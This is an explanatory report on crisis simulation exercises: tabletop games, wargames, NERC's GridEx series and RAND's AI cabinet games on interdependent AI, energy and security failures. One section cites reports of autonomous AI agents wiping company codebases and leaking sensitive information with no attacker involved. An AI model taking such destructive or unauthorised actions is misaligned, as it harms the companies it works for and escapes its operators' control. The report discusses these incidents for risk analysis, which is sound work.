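# Simulation exercises for linked AI, energy and security crises

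## How simulation exercises are built and how a crisis spreads between sectors

In a simulation exercise, people act out decisions in an invented crisis. The modern form comes from Prussia, where von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for a *Kriegsspiel* ("wargame") in the 1820s. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the armed forces of most countries adopted some version of it over the next two centuries, and businesses, emergency services and humanitarian groups now use it too.

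Exercises that cover AI, energy and security together usually center on a cascade, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. For example, a blackout can shut down the mobile network. Organizers also look for coordination failures, in which the parties may each act sensibly but reach a poor joint outcome because they lack shared information, clear authority or an agreed plan. Some of an exercise's results come from the players' decisions and others were built into the scenario, and it takes some care to tell them apart.

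### The formats

The simplest format is the tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which players talk through their response to a scenario that unfolds in stages. The US government's *HSEEP Manual* (2020), the federal doctrine for civilian exercises, sets modest goals for it, such as a better understanding of who is responsible for what. Players can misunderstand even basic responsibilities. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, recalls a homeland security game in which officers of a state emergency agency, who had expected federal help to arrive on its own, learned that they had to request it formally.

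A tabletop exercise cannot show whether people would do what they say they would do at three in the morning with half the staff unreachable. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, says insiders call a discussion presented as a game a BOGSAT, short for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". He gives less weight to a record that contains only what participants said than to the record of a real game.

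A wargame is a simulation exercise with an opponent whose choices affect the outcome, though specialists do not quite agree on the definition. In 1990 Peter Perla, an analyst with three decades of work on naval games, wrote of players "representing the opposing sides", but he had dropped the phrase by 2007, according to a Naval Postgraduate School comparison of his definitions. NATO asks for players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback on results, so a storm could take the place of the enemy. The narrower definition, which requires an opponent, is more useful for comparing exercises because a thinking adversary, unlike a storm, looks for the weak point in a plan. A wargame can show how a plan might fail under that pressure, but not how often it would fail.

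In a role-play game, players speak and decide as an assigned person or organization. An engineer who plays the energy minister for a day may learn why ministers hesitate. But only experiments that compare role-players' choices with real decisions can show whether the real minister would decide the same way.

In a live operational exercise, participants carry out part of the response in real time. The *HSEEP Manual* divides these exercises into drills, which practice a single function; functional exercises, in which command staff respond while the movement of resources is usually simulated; and full-scale exercises, which move people and equipment. Live exercises are suited to measuring how long a crew takes to reach a substation or checking whether the backup radio works. Cost and safety limit their scope. For example, organizers will not cut power to a city for an exercise.

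The formats overlap. A UK government booklet on defence wargaming describes a spectrum from facilitated discussion through tabletop and "enhanced" tabletop exercises to the full adversarial wargame. A wargame can also include a live element. Rubel points out that when players pass orders over real communications equipment, the command process is real, and analysts can treat data about it much like data from an experiment run once.

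### Three meanings of "anticipate"

Organizers often say that an exercise helps people anticipate a crisis. They may mean that players find possibilities nobody had considered, test a plan, or predict what will happen, and each of these claims requires different evidence.

Thomas Schelling, an economist and Nobel laureate who took part in crisis games, made the best-known argument about unconsidered possibilities in a 1987 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length. He grants that games motivate people and let them float policies they would not yet propose in earnest, but he thinks ordinary analysis could in principle do the same. He argues that analysis is limited by an "impossibility theorem": nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". In a game, an opponent can do things the player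 would never have thought to list.

Strictly, the theorem applies to one person thinking alone, and a good meeting of several people can also overcome the limit it describes. A game adds an opponent with a motive to find the move that everyone else missed. During the Second World War, staff at the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit played out night attacks on convoys to see how a submarine might best approach. This led them to the idea, which proved correct, that German U-boats were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy.

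Testing a plan is more modest and often more productive. In 1905 Major General Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British army across the Channel with 42 vessels in seven days. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Someone could probably have calculated this from the shipping lists alone, but the game gave them a reason to do it.

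This kind of test can expose flaws in procedures as well as in timetables. A participant in the US crisis games of the early 1960s told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, about a game that Americans, British, French and Germans played to try out a new agreement. The agreement divided a crisis into stages and set out in advance what the allies would do at each. After two and a half days, the players agreed that its main effect was to make them argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next.

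Specialists are most suspicious of the claim that games can predict events. Rubel calls the knowledge from games "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and potential causal links, and that someone must still apply judgment to it. He draws on John Hanley, who ranked problems by how much about them is unknown. Rubel thinks games suit the problems with the most unknowns, whose basic elements are poorly understood, because no more exact method will work. The answers are correspondingly imprecise. A crisis that crosses several industries fits this description well, since few people know in detail how those industries depend on each other.

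Luck also matters when a game runs only once. Rubel describes a classroom game in which a small force heavily damaged a larger fleet after a run of five dice rolls with combined odds of about three in ten thousand. The UK Ministry of Defence says that wargames are not predictive and can show only that an outcome is plausible, not that it is probable, though repeated games with different players support firmer conclusions.

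Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that officers at the Naval War College had played the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. His remark is high praise for the breadth of the exercises, but it is weaker evidence of their predictive validity, which is how well the results of an exercise match what happens in reality. Officers who had played dozens of different wars could not have known beforehand which one they would get.

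In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that games are valuable because they give players a "synthetic experience" that changes them. A player has to act on what the organizers say and so treats it as real during the game, whereas a reader can enjoy a story without deciding whether to believe it. The psychological evidence for this is thin, and Perla and McGrady admit that the reading experiment they cite "doesn't prove much". They also warn that a vivid game can plant a false belief as firmly as a true one.

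### From objective to after-action report

Designers start with an objective, and how they word it can determine the result. *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, a set of university course slides, tells students to avoid the question "Can our city respond to a cyberattack?" and to ask where coordination between agencies breaks down. This is good advice for producing a lively exercise, but anyone who asks the second question has already assumed that coordination breaks down and will almost certainly find an example.

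The next step is to write the scenario, in which a single number can largely determine the outcome. In June 2001 former officials played Dark Winter, a US exercise on a smallpox attack, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. The organizers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. Perla and McGrady regard that rate as far too high, and it made the epidemic practically unstoppable. Nunn later told Congress how desperate the players had been. Their desperation was genuine, but it resulted from a rate the organizers had chosen before the game began. In an exercise about electricity, the repair time for a damaged substation or the hours of fuel in a generator tank can have the same effect.

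Omissions also distort a scenario. Perla and McGrady describe a "sanitary fantasy" in which nobody misbehaves and all the equipment works as promised. Such omissions are harder to spot than a wrong number because designers leave out what would embarrass them or what they cannot imagine.

The choice of players matters at least as much. In the 1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, built games about nuclear weapons and international politics. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in these games, while the social scientists held back. Anyone who watched only one division would have formed a firm view of nuclear crises without realising how much it depended on the players and the design of the game.

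It is unclear whether players are more or less aggressive than real decision-makers. Rubel finds them more aggressive than real commanders because no lives are at stake, no subordinates protest, and players don't have to live with the consequences after the game ends. The participant who spoke to WGBH remembered the opposite. The organizers of his games fed the teams false information to provoke them, but it rarely worked because senior officials would not be reckless even in a game. Both men may be right about the games they saw, since naval officers fighting a battle on a map face different temptations from officials considering nuclear war.

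The choice of roles determines whose problems come up in an exercise. According to the course slides, a game without a media role can't teach anything about crisis communication. By the same logic, if no telecoms company takes part in a blackout exercise, participants will tend to trace the trouble to the organizations that attended. Organizers can also remove a problem from the exercise by giving a player more authority than the real officeholder has.

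Once play begins, organizers give players injects, which are pieces of news or events. The *HSEEP Manual* explains that controllers in functional exercises usually work from a master list of events that keeps play "within predefined boundaries". This is reasonable for training, but if the list has the telephones failing at hour 14 regardless of where the players send their generators, the exercise cannot show that the crisis would spread this way, because the organizers assumed it would.

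The people who run the exercise form the control cell. They release the injects, play the absent parties and rule on the effects of decisions. In what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules determine the outcomes. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide them, sometimes by starting from the situation the sponsor needs next and working backward to what must have happened.

The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a game's controllers can become the "dominant player". The Naval War College's Global game of 2000 illustrates the risk. A small group of experts in the control cell played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions that allowed the American side to strike first and win overwhelmingly. The official judgment credited the victory to fast, networked command. Rubel, who observed the game, thinks the unrealistic leadership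 invalidated that conclusion.

Each turn in an exercise represents a period of crisis time, and its length affects which problems players face. If a turn covers one hour, players deal with hackers and press statements. Fuel deliveries come up only if a turn covers most of a day, and replacement transformers only if it covers months. Skipping ahead also has a drawback because, as Perla and McGrady note, people can deliberate only in real time. RAND's "Day After" format starts players in a future crisis and then returns them to the present.

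Note-takers then decide what to keep from the exercise. Rubel describes a large military organization that pooled results from many games and gave more weight to whatever came up most often. Its system collected senior experts' comments instead of the players' plans and decisions. The same experts were invited repeatedly, so their favorite opinions were treated as new evidence each time.

In the debrief, players and organizers discuss what happened, and they are tempted to skip the awkward parts. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese staff officers gamed their own plan. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the attack on the island. The plan depended on surprise, time was short, and the staff seem not to have pursued the question. They did not even order more searches in the direction an ambush would come from. Rubel calls such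 easily ignored results "whispers" and thinks they are often the most important thing a game produces.

The last step is the after-action report, a written account of what happened in an exercise and what should change. US doctrine pairs it with an improvement plan that lists corrective actions. The report's contents depend heavily on who writes it. A sponsor has budgets and doctrines to defend, and a contractor hopes for the next contract. Rubel would give the analysis to people with no stake in the answer and have them brief the head of the organization directly, before the staff can make the results look better.

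### How trouble travels between AI, energy and security

Electricity and telecoms depend on each other. Mobile masts, telephone exchanges and internet routers run on grid power, with backup batteries or diesel generators that last for hours or days. Grid operators use telecoms links to monitor and control distant substations and to direct repair crews. If a blackout outlasts the backup power, engineers can lose the links they need to restore electricity.

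Data centers tie computing to the same grid. They used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, April 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*), or about 55 gigawatts on average. The International Energy Agency expects their use to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the growth (Asianet Newsable, November 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). With loads of that size, problems can spread in both directions between data centers and the grid. A power cut forces a data center onto its generators. If several data centers detect a voltage dip and switch to their own supply at the same moment, the grid suddenly has more power than its remaining customers are using, which can destabilize it further.

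AI enters a crisis either as a tool of attack or as a component that fails. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, describes both. People use AI to help them hack and to fake photos and videos for extortion. AI agents, meaning systems with permission to act on their own, have also wiped company codebases and leaked sensitive information without any attacker. Jackson draws on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in hidden ways and leave little slack for correcting errors. Companies are now adding fast-acting agents to such systems, and Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to follow. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

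This is an argument by analogy. Most of the incidents on Jackson's list were small, and he himself places them at the lower end of the cost scale, so they do not show AI failures spreading between industries. A more immediate problem for crisis teams is telling attacks from accidents, since an intruder and a malfunctioning agent can send the same wrong command to a substation. Attribution, or working out who or what caused an incident, may take days. Until then, the safest choice is a no-regret action, one worth taking whichever explanation proves true.

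Fuel and chips connect the crisis to other countries. A government that can direct tanker trucks at home cannot order a foreign refinery to ship diesel, and the server chips that a damaged data center needs may come from a factory overseas. Disruptions in these foreign supplies take time to have an effect, so a two-day exercise can include a local fuel shortage but would hardly show the effects of a chip shortage.

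### Five injects over 48 hours

In an invented example, a region has a grid operator, a telecoms company, a fuel distributor, two hospitals and a data center that runs an AI service. The hospitals use the service to sort test results, and the grid operator uses it to schedule repair crews.

At hour 0 the grid operator's screens display false readings. An intruder is in the control system, but the players cannot yet rule out a faulty AI maintenance tool. At hour 6 the operator disconnects the affected substations to protect them, and the region loses power. The hospitals, the data center and three telephone exchanges start their generators, each with fuel for 36 hours. At hour 14 the batteries at the mobile masts run out. At hour 30 the distributor announces that it can deliver only six tanker loads of diesel before the generators run out of fuel. At hour 42 the AI service goes down.

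The outage resulted from how the distributor divided the fuel. It had six loads to meet requests for eight. The two hospitals and three exchanges needed one load each. The data center, which burns a load every 12 hours, had ordered three because nobody had told its managers when the power would return. The distributor followed its contracts and sent two loads to the hospitals, three to the data center and one to an exchange. The other two exchanges stopped at hour 42. They carried the data center's traffic, so customers could not reach its servers, even though the servers were still running and the data center's tanks were full.

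The grid operator's engineers expected to reconnect the data center at hour 50, and one load would have kept it running until hour 54. The distributor had six loads, exactly enough to send two to the hospitals, three to the exchanges and one to the data center.

| Inject | Information needed | Who holds it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0: cyberattack | Whether the intruder is in other networks | National cyber agency | Each company, for its own network |
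| Hour 6: power loss | Which exchanges carry the grid's control links | Telecoms company | Grid operator, which sets the order of reconnection |
| Hour 14: telecoms loss | Which districts cannot make emergency calls | Telecoms company | Regional government, which has portable generators |
| Hour 30: fuel shortage | Tank levels, and when power will return | Site managers; grid operator | Energy ministry, which can override fuel contracts |
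| Hour 42: AI service outage | Which hospital and repair tasks have stopped | Hospitals; grid operator | AI company, which can move customers to a data center elsewhere |

In every row, one party has the information and another has the power to act on it. The fuel shortage is the worst case because the ministry needs facts from several organizations, and they have had trouble phoning one another since hour 14. Pooling the tank levels and reconnection times at hour 6 would have been a no-regret action, since it would have been equally useful whether the cause was a software fault or an attack.

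How the control cell handles hour 42 determines whether the players can discover any of this. If it applies a rule that an exchange without fuel stops, players who share their figures in time will keep the AI service running, and any outage will result from their decisions. If the events list makes the service fail at hour 42 regardless, even a team that divides the fuel perfectly will suffer the outage, so the after-action report cannot count it as evidence of poor coordination. Even under the fairer approach, the organizers chose the six tankers, the 36-hour tanks and the exchanges the data center relied on. The players determine only whether anyone asks the grid operator when the power will be back and whether the ministry hears the answer before the trucks leave.

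## GridEx, a power-grid attack rehearsed by hundreds of organizations

GridEx is the largest security exercise for the North American power grid. Every two years, utilities, government agencies and companies from related industries spend two days responding to an invented attack on the grid. On a third day, industry and government leaders discuss how they would handle such an attack. The organizer is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability rules for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. It runs GridEx through its Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which warns power companies about threats.

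NERC has held GridEx since 2011 and publishes a report after each round. Most crisis exercises happen only once, but a repeated series lets readers compare what went wrong from one round to the next.

### One storyline, hundreds of local versions

NERC calls the two-day part distributed play because players participate from their own workplaces. According to the 2025 registration notice posted by SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, players receive a series of injects (scripted events) and use exercise tools that describe the simulated conditions. They practice their internal procedures and exchange simulated messages with other organizations. A control cell near Washington manages the play and collects the lessons.

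Each organization also has its own planners, who adapt the common scenario to local equipment and concerns. Jesse Sythe, who now manages GridEx, coordinated five rounds of it at a utility's control center in Connecticut. He managed the injects, built scenarios for a full control-room simulator and drew up the action items afterwards, according to the security consultancy Gate 15 (2026). The Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a federal agency that sells hydropower, reported that more than 120 people played across its regions and headquarters in 2021 while planners and evaluators watched.

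GridEx is closer to several hundred exercises with a shared storyline than to one large exercise, because organizations tailor the scenario locally. This makes the play more realistic, since operators face the loss of substations they know, but it also makes the results hard to combine, because one utility may have faced a much harsher version than its neighbor.

GridEx is "purposely designed to overwhelm even the most prepared organizations", NERC official Matt Duncan said in CyberScoop's *‘GridEx’ offers stiff security test for an industry that welcomes the challenge*. That is a sensible way to train people, because a utility that copes easily learns little. But if the organizers keep adding problems until the players can't cope, their failure isn't evidence of how the grid would fare in a real attack. The useful evidence is in the details, such as a phone call that nobody knew how to make.

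The executive tabletop is a smaller event in which industry and government leaders talk through a severe version of the crisis. They discuss questions that control-room operators cannot settle, such as what help the government would give.

Some organizations also have a regulatory reason to take part. In *GridEx VIII*, Graham (2025), the security and compliance chief of the North Dakota power cooperative Basin Electric, points out that utilities can use GridEx to help meet mandatory security standards. One of these standards requires them to test their incident response plans at least every 15 months. This incentive brings in organizations that might otherwise stay away, but it could also tempt a busy utility to choose a version of the exercise it can finish comfortably.

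### GridEx VIII

The eighth round took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, followed by the executive tabletop on 20 November. More than 370 organizations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025), which represents publicly owned utilities. SkySafe's *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026) gives the totals as 378 organizations and over 28,000 people.

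GridEx grew partly because it became easier to join. SecurityWeek (2025) credits new participation options and reports a 70% increase in small and medium-sized utilities, a group earlier GridEx reports had called for more participation from. Graham describes one of the new tools, "GridEx-in-a-Box", a scaled-down package with two short scenarios, one on physical security and one on cybersecurity. A utility picks the injects that suit its systems. Another option is a set of slides with facilitator notes. These tools are probably the only realistic way to reach a utility with a handful of office staff, but a planner choosing injects could omit the one that would have caused the most trouble.

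The main scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) lists a sporting event, drones and military threats among its elements. The sporting event was topical because the United States, Canada and Mexico were due to host the football World Cup the following summer. SkySafe also lists cyberattacks, coordinated physical incidents at substations and disruptions to telecoms. Utility Dive reports that in one part of the scenario, several drones targeted a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power station, where the plant connects to the grid. The drone activity contributed to load shedding, in which grid operators deliberately cut off some customers because there is too little power for everyone.

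In some local versions operators probably chose to disconnect a district themselves, while in others an inject simply announced that customers had lost power.

NERC released its report on 2 March 2026, with observations and recommendations from both parts of the exercise, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* quotes three of the recommendations.

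One concerns military bases, most of which buy their electricity from civilian utilities. NERC wants US and Canadian defense installations to work with the power industry on a "common operating picture", a shared view of the situation as it develops, and on a shared understanding of how reliable the supply to critical defense sites must be. The problem resembles the fuel shortage in the invented example above, because the utility decides which lines to repair first but the base commander is the one who knows which buildings must have power.

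NERC also recommended that reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council improve how they communicate so that they can stay in touch during a large emergency. Reliability coordinators monitor the grid across a wide region and can order utilities to act. The council is a group of utility chief executives that serves as the industry's main link to the US government. If the two lose contact, the coordinators can't tell the executives briefing the government what state the grid is in, and officials may act on information that is hours old.

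The remaining recommendation is that the two federal governments help the industry identify technology it can legally use against drones and clarify what support is available.

### Who may stop a drone?

The planners of GridEx VIII wrote the attacks and the damage into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence of what drones can do. SkySafe, which sells drone detection, says the exercise "showed that drones can be used to coordinate attacks". Drones may well be able to do this, as the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East suggest.

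Participants reported that government agencies had issued a "variety of guidance" on which rules apply to detecting drones and which technologies a utility may use. Kimberly Mielcarek, a NERC vice president, told Utility Dive that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, treats drones like any other aircraft and grants very few exceptions to the ban on interfering with them. Utilities can use detection equipment to learn what normal traffic looks like near their sites, but they can deal with drones "only after they are safely on the ground ...".

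This finding does not depend on how realistic the scenario was. Substation staff need to know what they may do about a drone whether or not a hostile state ever sends one, and anyone can check the players' complaint against the actual rules. Those rules changed in December 2025, a month after the exercise, when the annual US defense act expanded the powers of state and local police to detect, track and stop drones that pose a credible threat, according to Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, another drone defense company. The act may make it easier for a utility to get help, but the utility must still wait for someone else to arrive. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, is asking for companies to have the power to intercept drones themselves.

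Real incidents suggest how long the wait can be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's log of suspicious events at nuclear sites lists a series of drone flights in 2025 and 2026. At about 11:10 p.m. on 24 March 2026, staff at the Byron plant in Illinois saw a drone over the protected area and contacted the FBI, the FAA and the county sheriff's department. About an hour later, security officers and local police identified two drones, and the flights continued until 1:30 a.m. At Braidwood, another Illinois plant, a drone stayed in the area for about ten minutes one evening in September 2025. Staff notified the sheriff and the FBI and "attempted to contact the FAA".

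None of these cases involved an attack, and the log lists them as unresolved. They match the opening minutes of the GridEx scenario but not what followed. Melissa Swisher of SkySafe told Utility Dive that most drone incidents near critical infrastructure seem to involve surveillance. The closest known case to the scenario is a drone that crashed in 2020. Federal law enforcement warned in 2021 that someone appeared to have modified it to target energy infrastructure.

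Until the law changes further, the practical advice is modest. PNNL, a US national laboratory, suggests that utilities put up "No Drone" signs, train staff to report unusual flights, and get to know the local police and the FAA's law enforcement specialists. It also suggests that states improve and rehearse their plans for handling requests to take down a drone. These steps are useful even if no attack comes, because a utility needs the same contacts to deal with a hobbyist's drone as with a saboteur's.

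### Four rounds compared

The 48% rise in participation at GridEx VIII reversed only part of an earlier decline. GridEx V drew more than 500 organizations in 2019, and GridEx VI drew just under 300 in 2021, during the pandemic. Participation fell to about 250 for GridEx VII in 2023, the second decline in a row, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx* page.

By contrast, the number of participants rose from 7,000 in 2019, by NERC's count, to 28,000 in 2025, or from fewer than 14 per organization to about 74. Utilities may now involve far more of their staff, but the fivefold increase per organization could also reflect a different way of counting, so the number of organizations is the safer measure.

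| Exercise | Organizations | Main elements of the scenario | Prominent recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx V (2019) | More than 500 | Cyber and physical attack on electricity and gas | Revise emergency plans to cover work with all levels of government |
| GridEx VI (2021) | Just under 300 | Cyberattacks and disinformation, with telecoms down | Coordinate with gas suppliers, in routine operations and in emergencies |
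| GridEx VII (2023) | About 250 | Large crisis affecting communications and energy markets | Backup voice and data links; a framework for long market disruptions; closer federal contact with industry |
| GridEx VIII (2025) | 378 | Cyberattacks, drones, sabotage, military threats, telecoms disruption | Shared picture with defense sites; better links between coordinators and executives; clear rules on drones |

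In 2019, leaders at the tabletop exercise had to restore the grid after a combined attack on electricity and natural gas, according to HSToday. The two systems depend on each other because gas fuels many power stations and some of the equipment that moves gas through pipelines runs on electricity. NERC's *GridEx V Report Recommends Emergency Response Plan Reviews, Enhanced Cross-Sector Coordination* mainly recommended that utilities and reliability coordinators review their emergency plans to allow for the complicated work they would have to do with every level of government. Participants also asked for more cybersecurity exercises, and the program promised to look for them.

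Two years later, executives had to work out how to restore power without cell service or other telecoms while facing cyberattacks and disinformation, according to Synack's *Dire grid hacking scenario sparked “shields up” approach to Russian threat*. NERC's *Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event* lists closer coordination with natural gas providers as its first recommendation.

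GridEx VII's tabletop produced the list of aims that best matches what people in the industry now discuss. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* reports three: options for keeping voice and data links running, a better operating framework for long disruptions to energy markets, and better coordination between federal governments and industry. In much of North America, regional operators run energy markets as auctions that determine which power stations run and what their owners earn. In a short outage, an operator can tell plants to run and settle the bills later. If the auctions stop for weeks, plant owners have to keep buying fuel without knowing what price they will get for the power, and some may run short of cash.

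### What a repeated recommendation proves

Contact between industry and government comes up in 2019, 2023 and 2025. Communications links come up in 2023 and again in 2025, though in 2025 only for links between reliability coordinators and executives. Market rules are prominent only in 2023. Several explanations fit the repeats equally well, including the one critics might give, that the industry doesn't act on its own reports.

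The most obvious reason the same recommendation recurs is the scenario. Organizers cut the executives off from telecoms in 2021 and disrupted telecoms again in 2025. Months before GridEx VIII took place, its stated aims included documenting the state of communications technology and finding places to make it more resilient. Players who lose telecoms during an exercise will recommend backup communications. That recommendation may be right, since power and telecoms depend on each other, but its reappearance in a later report mainly shows that the organizers kept testing the same thing.

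Changes in who takes part could have the same effect. A small utility that first joined in 2025 may have discovered problems that larger ones solved years ago. Some recommendations, such as "coordinate better with government," are also so broad that nobody could ever finish them.

The narrower wording in 2025 may be a sign of progress. In 2023 the concern was coordination between whole governments and a whole industry, while in 2025 NERC named two particular bodies that needed a better way to reach each other. The general problem may have eased enough for people to notice a more specific weakness, or a different scenario may have tested a different connection between organizations.

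For the same reason, a recommendation may disappear from later summaries without anyone having carried it out. Coordination with gas suppliers was the first recommendation in NERC's 2021 summary, two years after an exercise that simulated an attack on the gas system. It is not among the three recommendations that ThreatBeat reproduces from 2025, when the planners had shifted their focus to drones.

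Concrete changes are better evidence of follow-through, and the strongest example is the cyber mutual assistance program. Utilities have long sent repair crews to one another after storms, and the program extends this practice to restoring computer systems after a cyberattack. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council developed it in response to earlier GridEx rounds, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx unites electric power industry, government to strengthen energy grid security training*. By 2019 its members served about 80% of US electricity customers and 75% of natural gas customers. More small and medium-sized utilities also took part in GridEx in 2025, in line with an earlier recommendation.

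Other evidence is weaker. After GridEx VII, participants in the tabletop exercise met again in late March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations, and the E-ISAC began an action plan. The follow-up included practical matters such as a satellite-phone directory and a backup for a hotline. Manny Cancel, who then led the E-ISAC, told reporters that some companies had already started to act, and that lessons are of no use "if we don't put them into practice". In 2022, NERC and federal officials said GridEx VI had helped the industry prepare for the threats it faced after Russia invaded Ukraine, RTO Insider reported. They may be right, but they had run or sponsored the exercise.

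Small, specific lessons are easier to check. One GridEx led New England's grid operator to plan improvements to its 21-day forecast of energy shortages, and anyone can look at the forecast a year later to see whether it has changed. A public list of every recommendation, with its owner, deadline and current status, would allow the same check for the whole series. Sythe's job includes following up on action items, so much of the information for such a list presumably exists.

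### An exercise with three industries

GridEx has long included other industries, and gas, water and telecoms companies took part in 2025. But it is still an electricity exercise, in which the grid fails and the failure affects everyone else. In March 2024, finance, energy and telecoms companies held a joint exercise.

Including finance adds a link that GridEx reached only through energy markets. Banks need power and data connections to process payments. Utilities need working payments to buy fuel and pay contractors, particularly in a long outage when customers may not be paying their bills. If a scenario starts with a grid attack, participants will see the banks' dependence early and the utilities' dependence late, if at all, because two days of play rarely reach the end of a billing month. Starting the crisis in a bank or a telephone network would reverse the order. Where the crisis begins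 matters more than the number of participants, and a few dozen people from three industries could find a problem that 28,000 people in an electricity exercise would miss.

### The data centers that left the grid

The strongest real-world test of GridEx's choice of scenario was an equipment failure with no attacker. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centers. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, as it normally does, but each attempt met the same fault. According to NERC's review, there were six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and briefly lowered the voltage across the area.

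Most customers would have noticed flickering lights at worst. Data centers are more sensitive, and many have protective equipment that switches the building to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute. The building then stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. About 60 data centers disconnected at almost the same time, removing roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than a large nuclear reactor produces.

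With so much demand gone, frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to take equipment out of service to lower the voltage. They succeeded, and there was no blackout. But excess voltage can cause one, as it did in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, and the Virginia cluster has kept growing. In 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious, requiring companies to act on the loss of data-center load, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Reliability* collection.

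No published description of a GridEx scenario includes this kind of event. Security Magazine lists the elements used in the first decade: malware in industrial control systems, ransomware, attacks that flood websites with traffic, compromised suppliers, rifle fire at substations and explosions at gas pipelines. HSToday describes the joint attack on electricity and gas in 2019, and Synack describes cyberattacks, disinformation and phone outages in 2021. Daily Energy Insider reports trouble with communications and markets in 2023. For 2025, Utility Dive, RTO Insider and SkySafe between them mention drones, sabotage, cyberattacks, telecoms failures, military threats and a sporting event. GridEx VIII did include load shedding, but there operators cut off customers because power was short, whereas in Virginia customers disconnected on their own and power was briefly in surplus.

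Some organizations may still have rehearsed it, because local planners can write their own injects, and a utility with many data centers had good reason to add this one in 2025. But it was not a prominent part of the common scenario, so most of the 378 organizations probably did not play it.

The omission is reasonable in part, because GridEx is a security exercise and engineers can study a voltage problem better with computer models than with role-players. But an attack could set off the same chain of events. GridEx scenarios have included rifle fire at a substation for years, and a damaged line causes voltage dips whether a gunman or a worn-out part caused the damage. Control room operators would see demand drop suddenly before they knew why.

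NERC also warns of dangers other than attacks. In *Testimony of James B. Robb*, NERC's chief executive told a congressional subcommittee that the central challenge is a shortage of supply, because demand for electricity is growing faster than the means to meet it (Robb, 2026). He warned of more frequent and more serious long disruptions. Utilities can use GridEx to rehearse part of the response, since they ration power and call the governor in much the same way whatever caused the shortage. The exercise is less suited to a crisis that has no attacker and no clear start.

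GridEx IX will take place in 2027, and registration was open by October 2026. A planner in Virginia or Texas who wants to include a sudden disconnection of data centers will need to know how many voltage dips each site tolerates and how long its staff take to reconnect. The data centers' owners have those figures, so planners would need to involve them before writing that part of the scenario.

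## RAND's cabinet games on AI-driven cyberattacks

Most GridEx players work for utilities or the agencies that deal with them. RAND runs a much smaller exercise about decisions at the top of government, such as whom to blame for an attack and which systems to switch off. Ten to 16 people spend two hours acting as a national security cabinet in a crisis involving advanced AI. By October 2025, RAND had held 52 of these sessions using nine scenarios, according to team member Girven, who describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

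Robot Insurgency is the scenario most closely related to infrastructure. RAND ran it four times in 2025, and its European branch later used the same format with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND also has a game for business and civic leaders.

### How the "Day After" format works

RAND developed the format in the early 1990s to study what the United States should do if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. More than 200 officials, analysts and journalists took part. In groups of six to 12, they wrote memos to the president about the day a country's nuclear status changed and the day after someone used a nuclear weapon. They then went back to a "day before", months or years earlier, when better policies might still have prevented the crisis.

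Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, say they did not hold a two-sided wargame because each game could have taken a different course, and they wanted to compare how different groups handled the same problem. Running a wargame would also have distracted them from watching the players. The drawback is that nobody plays the enemy, so only the scenario's writers can surprise the players.

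RAND soon applied the format to computer networks. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, describe an exercise played by three groups and set in the year 2000, in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia while information systems fail in the United States. The exercise highlighted how hard it would be to tell an attack from an accident, a system failure or a hacker's prank. The more players learned about the danger and debated it, the more seriously they took it. Their concern may have been justified, but spending hours discussing any threat is likely to make a group more worried about it.

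In the AI version, each player acts as a member of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. Players represent their department's interests but need not imitate the person who holds the post, and they do not have to prepare. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

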